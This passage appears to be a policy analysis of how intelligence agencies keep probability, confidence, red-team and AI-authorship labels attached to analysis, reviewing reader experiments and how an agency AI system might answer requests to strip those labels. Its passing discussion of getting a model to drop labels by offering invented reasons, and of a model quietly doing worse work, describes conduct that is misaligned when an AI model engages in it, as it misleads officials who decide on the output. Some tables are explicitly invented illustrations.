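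The announcement did not name the other 16 products, so the public can't tell whether a quotation from a 2019 CIA report comes from one of them. It also did not say how many of the 19 were withdrawn and how many were revised, which matters to anyone who has quoted one. "Retraction" isn't among ODNI's five terms, but ODNI's rules for those terms cover the notices that agencies send to recipients, not press releases. People inside the agencies may have received notices with the proper terms.

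Suppose one of the products went to 50 people, and ten of them quoted it in memos that each reached 20 others. The recall notice reaches the original 50, but up to 200 more people have read a quotation and may never hear of the recall. A registry could search the agency's stored memos for the product's identifier and then for its wording, and the agency could notify everyone who received a matching memo. Fuzzy matching is useful because a missed memo leaves a withdrawn claim in circulation, while a person can dismiss a false match in a minute. The search would still miss spoken briefings, handwritten notes and anything on a system it couldn't reach.

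A withdrawn product should stay in the registry with its recall notice, because someone may later dispute the recall. The exception is when the law requires its removal, as it may in a FISA case. The CIA's finding of political bias, for example, is the agency's own judgment about work from before Ratcliffe became director, and outsiders can check that judgment only for the three products the agency released. If the originals were deleted, even cleared investigators couldn't compare them with the reasons given for the recall.

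### Choosing between the three

An agency that can afford only one of these should build the registry, because the agency already has most of the documents and the registry is the only one of the three that can recover a dissent or a red-team label from a copied sentence. Metadata is worth adding to files that move whole between the agencies' own systems, where it can also supply labels to the registry. A watermark is mostly useful for long texts of unknown origin. An agency that uses more than one method should compare the results, because a file whose metadata lists a human author may still contain an AI system's watermark.

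| | Bound metadata | Statistical watermark | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Any label the agency enters | AI authorship | Any label stored with the original, including later recalls |
| How it is tied to the text | Tags, a wrapper or a signed hash | Choice of words | A match with the stored text or an identifier |
| Copying one paragraph | Usually lost; may survive between compatible programs | Survives, but needs about 190 tokens for reliable detection | Usually found |
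| Retyping it | Lost | Survives with the same limit | Usually found, even with small errors |
| Taking a screenshot | Lost | Survives if software can read the text | Found if software can read the text |
| Summarising it | Lost unless the software writes new metadata | Lost; the new model may add its own | Uncertain without an identifier |

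## Whether readers use the labels that reach them

Keeping a label attached, or recovering it from a registry, helps only if it changes what the reader concludes. Experiments suggest readers understand likelihood words fairly well when a number appears beside them. Results for confidence levels and notices of AI authorship are less encouraging.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the scale in Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Everyone read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words, and the other three could also see the official ranges, presented differently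 to each group.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the part that the reader's range and the official range share, divided by the total span of both. This measure is harsh, since someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60% despite being entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, called it "unduly punitive", though their re-analysis of the same data supported the original conclusion. The last column of the table avoids this problem and also shows a clear advantage for brackets.

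The link to the table helped little, largely because people rarely used it. Only 47% of that group opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two sentences out of eight. A scale printed at the back of a product takes more effort to consult than a link, so it probably helps even less.

People in the brackets group could have scored 100% by copying the numbers in front of them. The average of 66% suggests that many preferred their own understanding of the word to the official definition. The test measured what readers thought the writers meant, which is easier to change than how readers would act on it.

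Wintle and colleagues followed up studies by Budescu and others on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In one, readers' interpretations agreed with the panel's scale 27% of the time with a link to the table and 40% with numbers in brackets. In another, the figures were 21% with words only, 19% with the table and 30% with brackets. Agreement may have been lower because the panel's ranges overlap. Its "likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything it calls "very likely".

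In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, they raise the option of printing only the numerical range. American agencies can't drop the words, because Directive 203 requires a term from its list, but they can add the range in brackets.

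### The trouble with "unlikely" and "remote"

Negative terms such as "unlikely" most need a number attached, because people interpret them less consistently than positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people put "very likely" at 84% on average, within the directive's range of 80–95%, but individual answers varied widely.

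The order of the word and the number also affects how readers interpret a probability. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes research in which people associated "unlikely" and "improbable" mostly with outcomes that never happen. When they read "unlikely (20% chance)", they still tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range. When they read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about equally above and below the correct one.

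The dissent in the Country B sample should therefore put the number first: "One office puts the chance of a coastal move at 20–45% (unlikely)." This wording also passes the quotation test, because "a coastal move" is not a sentence. The main judgment can stay as "will likely (55–80%) move", since this research concerned negative terms and "likely" is harder to remove next to the verb.

"Remote" may be a worse choice than "unlikely", especially when writing for allies. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to turn English likelihood terms into percentages. Answers for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%, although the British scale the researchers took it from gives it a midpoint of 2.5%. The median for "highly unlikely" was only 10%, so the group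 as a whole wrongly treated "remote chance" as the more likely of the two. Directive 203 allows "remote" for 1–5%, but an analyst writing for allies would do better to use "almost no chance" and add the range.

Graphics that show probability also need a key. Dhami and colleagues drew lines linking suspects to an insurgent group and varied their darkness or thickness to show how probable each link was. Without instructions, 93% of participants took thicker lines to mean a higher probability and 81% took darker lines that way, so nearly a fifth of readers might misread a chart that has shaded lines and no key.

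An agency could also change the scale instead of its presentation. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the way people already use probability words, and found that readers understood them better than the official American and British scales. But a scale that fits one group of readers may not fit another, as the Dutch results suggest, and brackets work without anyone having to agree on a new scale.

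### Why the word should stay

Numbers help readers identify the intended probability, but they may not make readers feel less sure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* compared verbal and numerical caveats in an experiment with about 2,300 people. When the caveat concerned a statistic's current value, the average rating of uncertainty was 3.72 with no caveat, 3.70 with a numerical one and 4.54 with a verbal one. The verbal caveat had a moderate effect of 0.55 standard deviations.

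Likelihood words can also suggest what to do. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that these words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, while numbers did the opposite. "An attack is unlikely" may therefore sound like advice not to prepare for one. A commander could sensibly prepare for a 20% chance of attack, and stating the number makes that easier to see.

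Their results give analysts little reason to choose numbers or words to protect their own reputations. Forecasters who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility with numbers if it happened and with words if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

### Confidence levels and the reasons behind them

In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave people descriptions of three overseas military operations, each with an analyst's judgment. They estimated the probability and said whether they would approve or delay the operation. Someone who reads "low confidence" should give a wider range of estimates and be slower to approve. Participants in the first two experiments (275 and 796 people) did not use the confidence level correctly for either task. A scale or a range in the text helped participants interpret the likelihood but not the confidence level,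 even when Duke varied the width of the range to match the confidence.

Telling people where the analyst's uncertainty came from was more promising. Duke tested this in two experiments and reports that in one, with 510 participants, approval of the operation matched the confidence level more closely.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far analysts disagree, and how much the estimate could change with further study. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington. Each person read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a ban on air travel.

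The hostage scenario varied the analysts' estimate of the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound (60% or 75%), how much reliable evidence they had (little or much), how much they disagreed (minimally or significantly), and whether they thought more investigation could substantially change their estimate. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so they could measure the effect of each factor separately.

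A higher probability, less disagreement and less room for change each increased people's support for acting. More reliable evidence did too, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The next table shows how willing people were to delay, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
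| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made a difference mainly when further study couldn't change the estimate, raising the average from 4.31 to 5.01. When further study could change it, people mostly wanted to wait, and disagreement had almost no effect.

These professionals read plain descriptions without the words "low confidence", so the survey doesn't show that they would have understood a confidence level. The survey and Duke's results together suggest that readers can use the reasons for low confidence better than the level itself. This fits the complaint from senior readers that led to the rule on separate sentences. NIU reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving likelihood as a percentage and confidence in the sources as a letter in 1976, but later dropped the scheme.

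A case from 2007 shows a confidence level affecting a decision when the reader also heard the reason for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on the memoir of Michael Hayden, who as CIA director briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was sure the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment with low confidence because the CIA couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush said his policy required an imminent threat, which low confidence made hard to justify, and decided not to strike. Hayden's pairing of certainty with low confidence, a kind NIU calls nonsensical, made sense because he said what was missing.

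Part of the effect could come from readers who see the reasons and discount the forecast twice, which the survey can't rule out. In standard decision theory, a 60% chance is worth the same however good the evidence is. But an official may reasonably want stronger evidence before sending soldiers into a compound, and the reliability of the evidence had its largest effect on whether people thought the decision would be hard to defend publicly.

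The Country B assessment gives the reason for its low confidence but not how much the estimate might change. A better version would be "We have low confidence in our forecast of a second missile brigade on Country B's coast, which another satellite pass could change substantially." This goes a little further than Directive 203, in which ODNI asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter the level of uncertainty.

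### Whether an AI notice changes belief

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns that analysts may give authoritative-sounding AI text too much weight, and that a busy analyst may accept it uncritically. She cites other research but offers no data of her own on how much weight analysts give such text, so her warning is a reason to test for the problem. It also concerns the analysts who work with AI drafts more than the officials who read the finished product. She recommends separating AI contributions from human ones and describing the prompts.

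If readers do give fluent AI text too much weight, telling them that an AI wrote it may not correct this. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

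The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The AI notice did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Support was 0.11 points higher with the notice than with no label (95% interval from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 points higher), so the notice could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. Of the people who saw the notice, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't simply missed it.

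Among older participants, however, the AI notice reduced support by about three points compared with the human label. The difference between those labels was also close to statistically significant (p = 0.063) when the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the label they saw.

The experiment may be a poor guide to how readers respond to a notice on an intelligence product. Its label described the AI model as an "expert", which NGA's "machine-generated" label does not. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and nobody had to act on the message. An official who has seen the agency's AI system make mistakes may react more strongly to a label. Gallegos and colleagues expect reactions to change as people become more familiar with AI, and recommend repeating the study.

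### Whether a notice damages trust in sound analysis

An agency might object that a notice will make officials dismiss good work because a machine drafted it. Some studies support this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another study, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to messages with an AI label.

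Other studies found that a lower opinion of the author didn't change what people did. In one, people who learned that advice came from an AI system rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a political message's quality don't necessarily match its effect on people's attitudes, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

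A notice will probably reduce readers' goodwill toward sound analysis somewhat, but have little effect on its influence. The same evidence suggests that it won't do much to protect readers from unsound analysis. It is still worth having because it prompts readers to ask who checked the work and helps investigators find similar paragraphs if the system turns out to be faulty.

More specific wording may reduce the loss of trust caused by an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Altay and Gilardi. According to its title, people distrust headlines with an AI label, even true or human-written ones, because they "assume full AI automation". If officials make the same assumption, "An AI system drafted this paragraph and an analyst checked it against the imagery" should reduce trust less than "AI-generated". The longer label is also more useful, provided that an analyst did check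 the paragraph.

### Remembering the claim but forgetting the warning

An official may understand a red-team label and, a few days later, remember only the claim "Country B means to attack." Psychologists call one version of this the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember it but forget the reason to distrust it.

The experiments on AI notices and confidence can't show whether this happens with intelligence labels. Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes straight after people read the message, and Friedman and Zeckhauser asked for judgments after each scenario. An agency could test it by giving two groups of officials the same red-team paragraph, one with the label and one without, and asking both how probable an attack is on the same day and again two weeks later. Invented results might look like this:

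| Group | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 20% | 30% |
| No label | 50% | 40% |

The rise from 20% to 30% would be a sleeper effect. If the labelled group had stayed at 20% while the unlabelled group fell to 40%, the gap would have narrowed only because the unlabelled message was losing its effect. Asking people whether they remember the label isn't enough, because someone can forget it and still doubt the claim.

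Forgetting a warning can raise belief only if the warning lowered it first. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI notice had no measurable effect even on the first day, so there was nothing to wear off. A red-team label probably lowers belief a lot, since readers learn that the agency hasn't endorsed the claim. Forgetting that label would therefore probably raise belief more than forgetting any other.

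Naming the red-team advocate in every sentence may help, though this is a guess. To make the mistake, an official would then have to remember the accusation but forget who made it. It is safer for the briefer to repeat the label whenever the claim comes up again, particularly in the meeting where officials decide what to do.

### Choosing labels for a small space

A slide with room for about 30 words could read:

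> Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days. This forecast is based on one imagery pass and one untested source, and another pass could change it.

The probability range stays beside the word it defines because readers rarely look it up elsewhere. Explaining why confidence is low takes priority over stating the level, which can go in the code in front of the paragraph. Duke's evidence suggests that a code such as LOW CONF will do little by itself, but it takes up only two words and helps readers who know the system. The code can also note AI authorship, since a full sentence about it would probably not change what readers believe.

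The slide leaves out the dissent on the assumption that another satellite pass is coming. If it isn't, the last sentence should be replaced with "One office puts the chance at 20–45% (unlikely)", because disagreement made the War College group more cautious when further study couldn't help. The full product must include the dissent either way. If the slide includes a red-team claim, its label comes before everything else, and the claim should be left out if the label doesn't fit.

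### When repetition makes readers stop looking

Label fatigue occurs when people see a label so often that they stop paying attention to it. It is a plausible risk for a notice that appears in the same words on every product, but the experiments here don't show how many repetitions cause it. The people who ignored Wintle and colleagues' table did so to avoid a click, not because they had seen it too often.

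A number that differs from one judgment to the next gives people a reason to read it each time, and one long trial suggests that such a label can stay useful. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its likelihood words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because the numbers seemed to imply scientific measurement, but they later got used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgments. This account comes from Barnes, who had promoted the numbers, and the trial had no comparison group.

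A notice that is the same on every product gives readers no reason to check one product rather than another. Suppose an agency issues 100 AI-drafted products and ten contain a serious error. If all 100 carry the same notice, a reader who checks the sources has to check ten products, on average, to find one error. Suppose instead that a stronger notice, "No analyst has checked the sources", appears on only 20 products, and eight of the errors are in those 20. A reader who checks those products finds one error for every two or three checked, and is more likely to keep checking.

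The agency should therefore keep the routine record of AI authorship in the paragraph code and save full sentences for exceptions. Likelihood ranges and red-team labels should still appear with every claim they apply to, because a reader may see only that claim.

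## Constraining the output or judging the requester's intent

Even if an agency labels its analysis carefully, a requester will eventually ask the AI system for a version without the labels. The system can constrain the form of its output, so that everyone gets a version that keeps certain labels, whatever their reason for asking. Or it can judge intent by working out why the person wants clean text and supplying it only when the reason seems good.

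Constraining the form of the output is usually better than judging the requester's intent, mainly because the requester is rarely the last reader. But a form that is too rigid will fail people who have good reasons to depart from it and drive some of them to other tools.

### The argument for a fixed form

An AI system can't tell from the wording alone why someone asks it to "write the strongest case that Country B means to attack, and leave off the header." The head of a red team might send this request because her office prints its own cover sheet, or an aide might send it because he wants a paper that looks like the agency's view.

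Some requests do show their purpose, though. If an aide writes "Take out 'low confidence', the minister hates it", it seems perverse for the system to ignore the reason. But if the system refuses only people who admit a bad reason, they will soon learn to write just "Take out 'low confidence'".

An AI model also rarely has information about a user's intent, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as a reason for writing explicit rules. This is less true inside an agency, where the system could have the requester's name and office and check whether a red-team tasking is on file. It might then guess most requesters' intent correctly, but it still couldn't predict who would later read the paper.

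A hypothetical example shows why later readers matter so much. Suppose an agency's system gets 1,000 requests for unlabelled red-team text, 950 from people with honest reasons and 50 from people who want a slanted paper. The system correctly flags 80% of the slanted requests and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It then refuses 135 people, 95 of them honest, and produces ten slanted papers.

It also releases 855 honest papers with no label. If later readers pass on only 5% of those as the agency's view, that adds about 43 misleading papers, four times as many as the slanted ones it missed. Even a perfect judge of intent would leave about 48, because it would release all 950 honest papers unlabelled. A label in the text protects readers in both cases.

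A fixed form also avoids casting suspicion on requesters. The red-team head and the aide get the same paragraph, and neither has to explain themselves. But treating everyone alike causes problems for people who need clean text. A speechwriter can't have an official read "(JUDGMENT//LOW CONF//MACHINE)" from a podium, and a tearline writer may have to remove a source description to protect the source.

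Most of these people need text without codes or source details, but they can use text that expresses uncertainty. An official can say "Country B will probably move a second brigade" aloud, for example. The agency should therefore specify what the reader must be able to learn and let the wording vary. A few requesters, such as someone writing a script for a war game, need an exception because any label would spoil the text.

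### Retyping the text and switching tools

No output format can stop a determined requester from retyping a paragraph without its labels or pasting it into another model to remove them. But if a label is inside a sentence, removing it requires changing the sentence, and whoever retypes it knows what they took out. A fixed format works better against careless requesters than dishonest ones, though it also stops the system from removing the labels for a dishonest requester.

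The risk that labels will push staff to unmarked tools is harder to address. If staff have to spend ten minutes arguing with the approved system about a slide, they will use a different one. Directive 505 offers little protection because most of it, including its rule on human accountability, doesn't apply to free public AI tools. Directive 203 still governs any analytic product made with them.

Security rules limit the problem by barring people from putting a Secret paragraph into a public chatbot, but they don't stop anyone from putting in an unclassified red-team paragraph. An agency should therefore require only a few labels and keep them short. It should also count how often people abandon the system after receiving a labelled version, because a rise would mean the labels are doing more harm than good.

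### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The rule for one-sided writing is still mostly about what the user typed, although the new first value sounds like a move towards judging intent.

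In March, OpenAI explained that a model may infer a user's preferred tone from hints, but that only an explicit instruction can override its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October version treats viewpoints the same way. Users and developers may ask for a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't infer one from what somebody seems to want to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

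Under these rules, a system that knows the minister favours a hard line on Country B shouldn't make the forecast firmer for him. If someone explicitly asks for the case that Country B intends to attack, the system can write it.

OpenAI requires an explicit instruction so that the change of stance stays "transparent and legible". The change is clear to the person who gave the instruction, but the instruction stays in the chat when the paper goes out, so the next reader doesn't know that anyone asked for a one-sided paper.

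Anthropic's equivalent document for its models is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which Claude and the user both know are not Claude's own view. A persuasive essay that a user asked for is performative, so writing it isn't lying, though Claude "might add a caveat". A minister who later reads the essay wasn't part of that exchange and may take it as sincere.

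Askell and Carlsmith treat that minister's case as a matter of harm rather than honesty. They don't want Claude to produce deceptive essays or summaries, or to help people who are trying to deceive. Whether Claude should write an unlabelled red-team paper therefore depends on weighing the likely harm, which again requires guessing the requester's purpose. For borderline requests, they suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best single reply to all of them. Here, that reply would have to serve the red-team head without giving the aide what he wants, which in practice means writing the paper in a fixed form.

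Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should avoid unnecessary warnings and disclaimers, but it should also not convey more confidence than it has, or mislead through selective emphasis or statements that are only technically true. Claude would therefore have good grounds to cut a six-line disclaimer from a slide, but much weaker grounds to cut the word "likely".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they favour rules when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation.

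The red-team label meets all three criteria. Without it, an agency can appear to be predicting a war, the system's guesses about the requester's purpose are unreliable, and an exception for good reasons encourages people to make them up. A notice of AI authorship on a slide is a weaker candidate, because a reader who misses it is unlikely to be misled about Country B.

Anthropic's document also warns that a model trained to recommend professional help even when this doesn't serve the user may generalise, and start to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. A model trained to add "low confidence" everywhere might generalise in a similar way, so it would be safer to have software outside the model attach the labels, as with the paragraph codes described earlier.

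Both companies let an agency set restrictions that its users can't undo. Askell and Carlsmith allow an "operator", the organisation that builds an application on Claude, to stop users from changing particular behaviours. According to Infobae, developers who build on OpenAI's models direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the developers' restrictions. An agency could instruct either company's model to name the red-team advocate in every sentence, and a requester's wish for a version without that attribution wouldn't override the instruction.

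However, these published rules may not cover the model an agency runs. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An agency that buys a specialised model should ask the developer which rules the model follows.

### How well the models follow the rules

OpenAI tested its own models against the Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules, though OpenAI calls this effect small. The scores predate the October version of the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect that version.

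The scores cover the whole document, so they don't show how often a model deletes a confidence level when someone asks. But they do suggest that an agency shouldn't rely on the model alone. If a model followed a labelling rule 87% of the time, and a requester tried three differently worded requests that succeeded or failed independently, the chance of getting at least one unlabelled version would be

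1 − 0.87³ = 0.34

or 34%. Software that checks the finished text for the required labels would reject the third attempt as readily as the first.

An agency could test how a model handles requests to remove labels by asking it for unlabelled versions of 40 invented intelligence products. It would make each request once with no reason, once with an honest reason such as a registered exercise, and once with a bad reason such as the minister's dislike of doubt, which gives 120 outputs per model. *SpecEval*, a 2025 method for checking models against their developers' published rules, uses one model to judge another, and the same arrangement would work here if people checked a sample of the judge's scores.

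The most useful result would be a comparison of how the model responds to different stated reasons. If it gives unlabeled text to anyone who mentions an exercise, its judgment of intent offers little protection, because everyone will soon know what to say. The agency should also count refusals of honest requests, since a model could get a perfect score for preserving labels by refusing everything.

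Published examples give little help with difficult cases, and thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new ones have obvious answers. An unlabelled red-team paper would be a better example, because the rules permit explicit one-sided writing but the person at risk is a reader outside the conversation.

### Four ways to respond

The system can respond in four ways, each of which can fail differently. It can supply the text with a shorter label, ask the purpose of the request, decline, or make a logged release. In a logged release, it supplies the text without labels and records who asked, what reason they gave and which labels it removed, while the registry keeps the labelled original.

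| Response | Cost if the requester is honest | Cost if the requester wants a slanted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter label | A few extra words | Small, unless the requester edits the text |
| Logged release | A minute to fill in the log | Readers get no warning, though an investigator can find out who asked |
| Ask the purpose | A delay, and perhaps an insult | The requester invents a purpose and gets the text |
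| Decline | Lost work or a switch to another tool | The requester writes it by hand or switches tools |

A shorter label is the only response with minor drawbacks in both columns, so it is a sensible default. How well it works depends on the request.

### "Fit it on one slide"

Almost everyone who asks for a slide just needs a slide, and the system can give them the 30-word version of the Country B sample from the previous section. ODNI tells agencies to apply the standards in Directive 203 in a way that suits a product's purpose, production timeline and customers, which allows for shorter labels.

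A requester who wanted the dissent left out would partly succeed, because that slide has no space for it. The system should therefore add a line to its reply, outside the slide, such as "I left out one office's dissent." That lets an honest requester mention the dissent when speaking and prevents a dishonest one from later claiming not to have known about it.

The other responses make little sense here. If the system logged every slide as a special release, the few entries worth investigating would be lost among thousands of routine ones. Asking why someone wants a slide would annoy honest staff and yield no useful information. A better question is whether another satellite pass is due, because the answer determines whether the dissent belongs on the slide. If the system declined the request, the aide would shorten the text himself in a hurry and would probably drop more labels.

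### "Write the strongest case for attack, without a header"

The system can do exactly this and still keep the label:

> The red-team advocate accuses Country B of planning an attack. The advocate treats one brigade as enough for deterrence, a second as useful only for a first strike, and the storm season as Country B's deadline.

There is no header. The head of the red team loses only a few words, and an aide who wants a slanted paper has to rewrite both sentences.

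The war-game script is the hard case because an officer who plays Country B's neighbour has to sound convinced, and "the red-team advocate accuses" would ruin the scene. A logged release works if the exercise is real. If it isn't, the system has put an unlabelled case for war into circulation, and the log helps only once somebody reads it. That mistake is serious enough to justify a second check, such as confirmation from the officer running the exercise. The script's title and dialogue could also name the exercise.

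Asking about purpose is weak protection because the system can't verify the answer, although, as Askell and Carlsmith point out, a person who gives a false reason takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. A tasking number is better because software can look it up. Declining requests would be a poor policy overall, because it would deprive the agency of contrarian analysis on account of a few people who might misuse it and who could write two unhedged sentences themselves.

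### "Turn the red-team paragraph into a key judgment"

This request differs from the others because it would add a false label. A key judgment is the agency's own view, and nobody at the agency has assessed whether Country B intends to attack.

Clubic describes a similar case from OpenAI's new examples. A user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family and has to report that it failed. Likewise, an AI system shouldn't invent a likelihood to make the red-team paragraph fit the template. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also clarified in August how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, and this request contains one.

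The purpose may still be innocent, for example if the analysts have since reviewed the red-team argument and adopted it. The system can find out without asking about anyone's motives by requesting the missing facts: who made the judgment, how likely they think an attack is, how confident they are, and on what basis. An honest analyst can answer in two minutes, while someone trying to pass off advocacy as analysis would have to make up an assessment and put a name to it.

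If no answer comes, the system should decline to write the key judgment. It can offer a shorter label in a separate box: "The agency has not assessed this red-team argument that Country B is planning an attack." If the system has misjudged an honest analyst, the refusal causes only a short delay. Releasing the judgment and logging the release would be the worst choice, because the log would show that the agency had published a forecast of war that nobody had made.

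ODNI's Directive 203 supports refusing here, even when the requester is senior, because it bars shaping assessments for advocacy of a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. A red-team paper can argue one side because readers can see from its label that it does so, but a key judgment carries no such label.

### "Prepare a releasable version for an ally"

The source description may have to come off here, but the other labels can stay:

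> Based on limited evidence, we judge that a second missile brigade is likely (55–80%) to move to Country B's coast within 60 days. We have low confidence in this forecast. One office judges the move unlikely (20–45%).

This version also reduces the damage from a wrong guess. If the requester mentioned an ally only as a pretext for removing the doubts, the pretext fails because the version for an ally still contains them. If the ally is real, its analysts get a forecast they can use. The system should leave out the red-team paragraph unless the requester asked for it, since an ally may not know the conventions.

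The release should also go in the log, so that the agency can send a correction if the untested source turns out to be a fabricator. The requester has already stated a purpose, so the system doesn't need to ask for it again. It should ask who authorised the release, because the sample's security marks bar foreigners from seeing it and a model can't waive them. If nobody has authorised it, the system can prepare a draft but shouldn't send it. Refusing even to draft would leave the ally relying on a rushed phone call when it might be deciding that evening whether to move its own ships.

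### "Delete 'low confidence', the minister dislikes it"

The minister's motive is unclear, even though this looks like the clearest case for judging intent. He may dislike doubt, or he may dislike the phrase, which senior American readers have also found confusing. The aide who passes on the message may not know which.

The system can give the same reply to a minister who finds "We have low confidence in this judgment" obscure and to one who wants certainty. It can replace the sentence with "This forecast rests on one imagery pass and one untested source, and another pass could change it." The new wording is clearer, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that the first minister will make better use of it, but it doesn't give the second the certainty he wanted. Directive 203 appears to allow the substitution.

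If the aide rejects every version that admits weakness, the system should decline to make the deletion and say openly that it is declining. Askell and Carlsmith recommend this stance, which they compare to a conscientious objector's, and they specifically object to a model that quietly does a worse job while implying it has done its best. The aide can still delete the two words himself in a second, but he has to do it knowingly, and the registry still has the original.

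Releasing the forecast without its caveat and logging the request would leave the minister deciding whether to mobilise based on a forecast that looks more certain than it is. This is true even though the requester is probably acting on orders and the log would show it. If the system wrongly assumes that the requester only dislikes jargon and deletes the caveat outright, the mistake could do far more harm than any offence caused by keeping it.

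In the United States, an analyst who faces this kind of pressure can go to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, who hears concerns about politicisation and lack of objectivity, normally in confidence. Analysts outside ODNI have to use their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures won't protect their confidentiality.

### Who answers for the result

ODNI's Directive 505 settles part of the argument by requiring agency personnel to remain "responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. They must also understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with, and they are accountable for keeping to it. An analyst who sends out a slanted paper is therefore responsible for it, even if a model wrote it on request.

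The same part of the directive limits how rigid a fixed form can be. Personnel must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings when appropriate. If a system labels a forecast "low confidence" and the analyst has good grounds for "moderate", she must be able to change the label. Locking it would let the system's output override the judgment of the person accountable for the forecast.

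An agency can satisfy both aims by letting analysts change a label but not delete it. When an analyst replaces "low" with "moderate", the software records her name, the time and her reason. A record like this would have shown who added the phrase about the US homeland to the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

Other parts of the directive would help enforce this. Agencies must periodically audit their AI systems and have procedures for reporting misuse, including anonymous complaints where appropriate. Auditors could pick 50 releases a month from a log of released text, ask each requester where the text went, and check whether its readers knew what it was.

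Accountability of this kind has two weaknesses. It works after the event, so an agency can punish an analyst for a misleading paper but can't undo the decision that followed. It can also become a formality, because an analyst who has to approve 40 releases a day may click through them without reading the text, even though the log names her as responsible.

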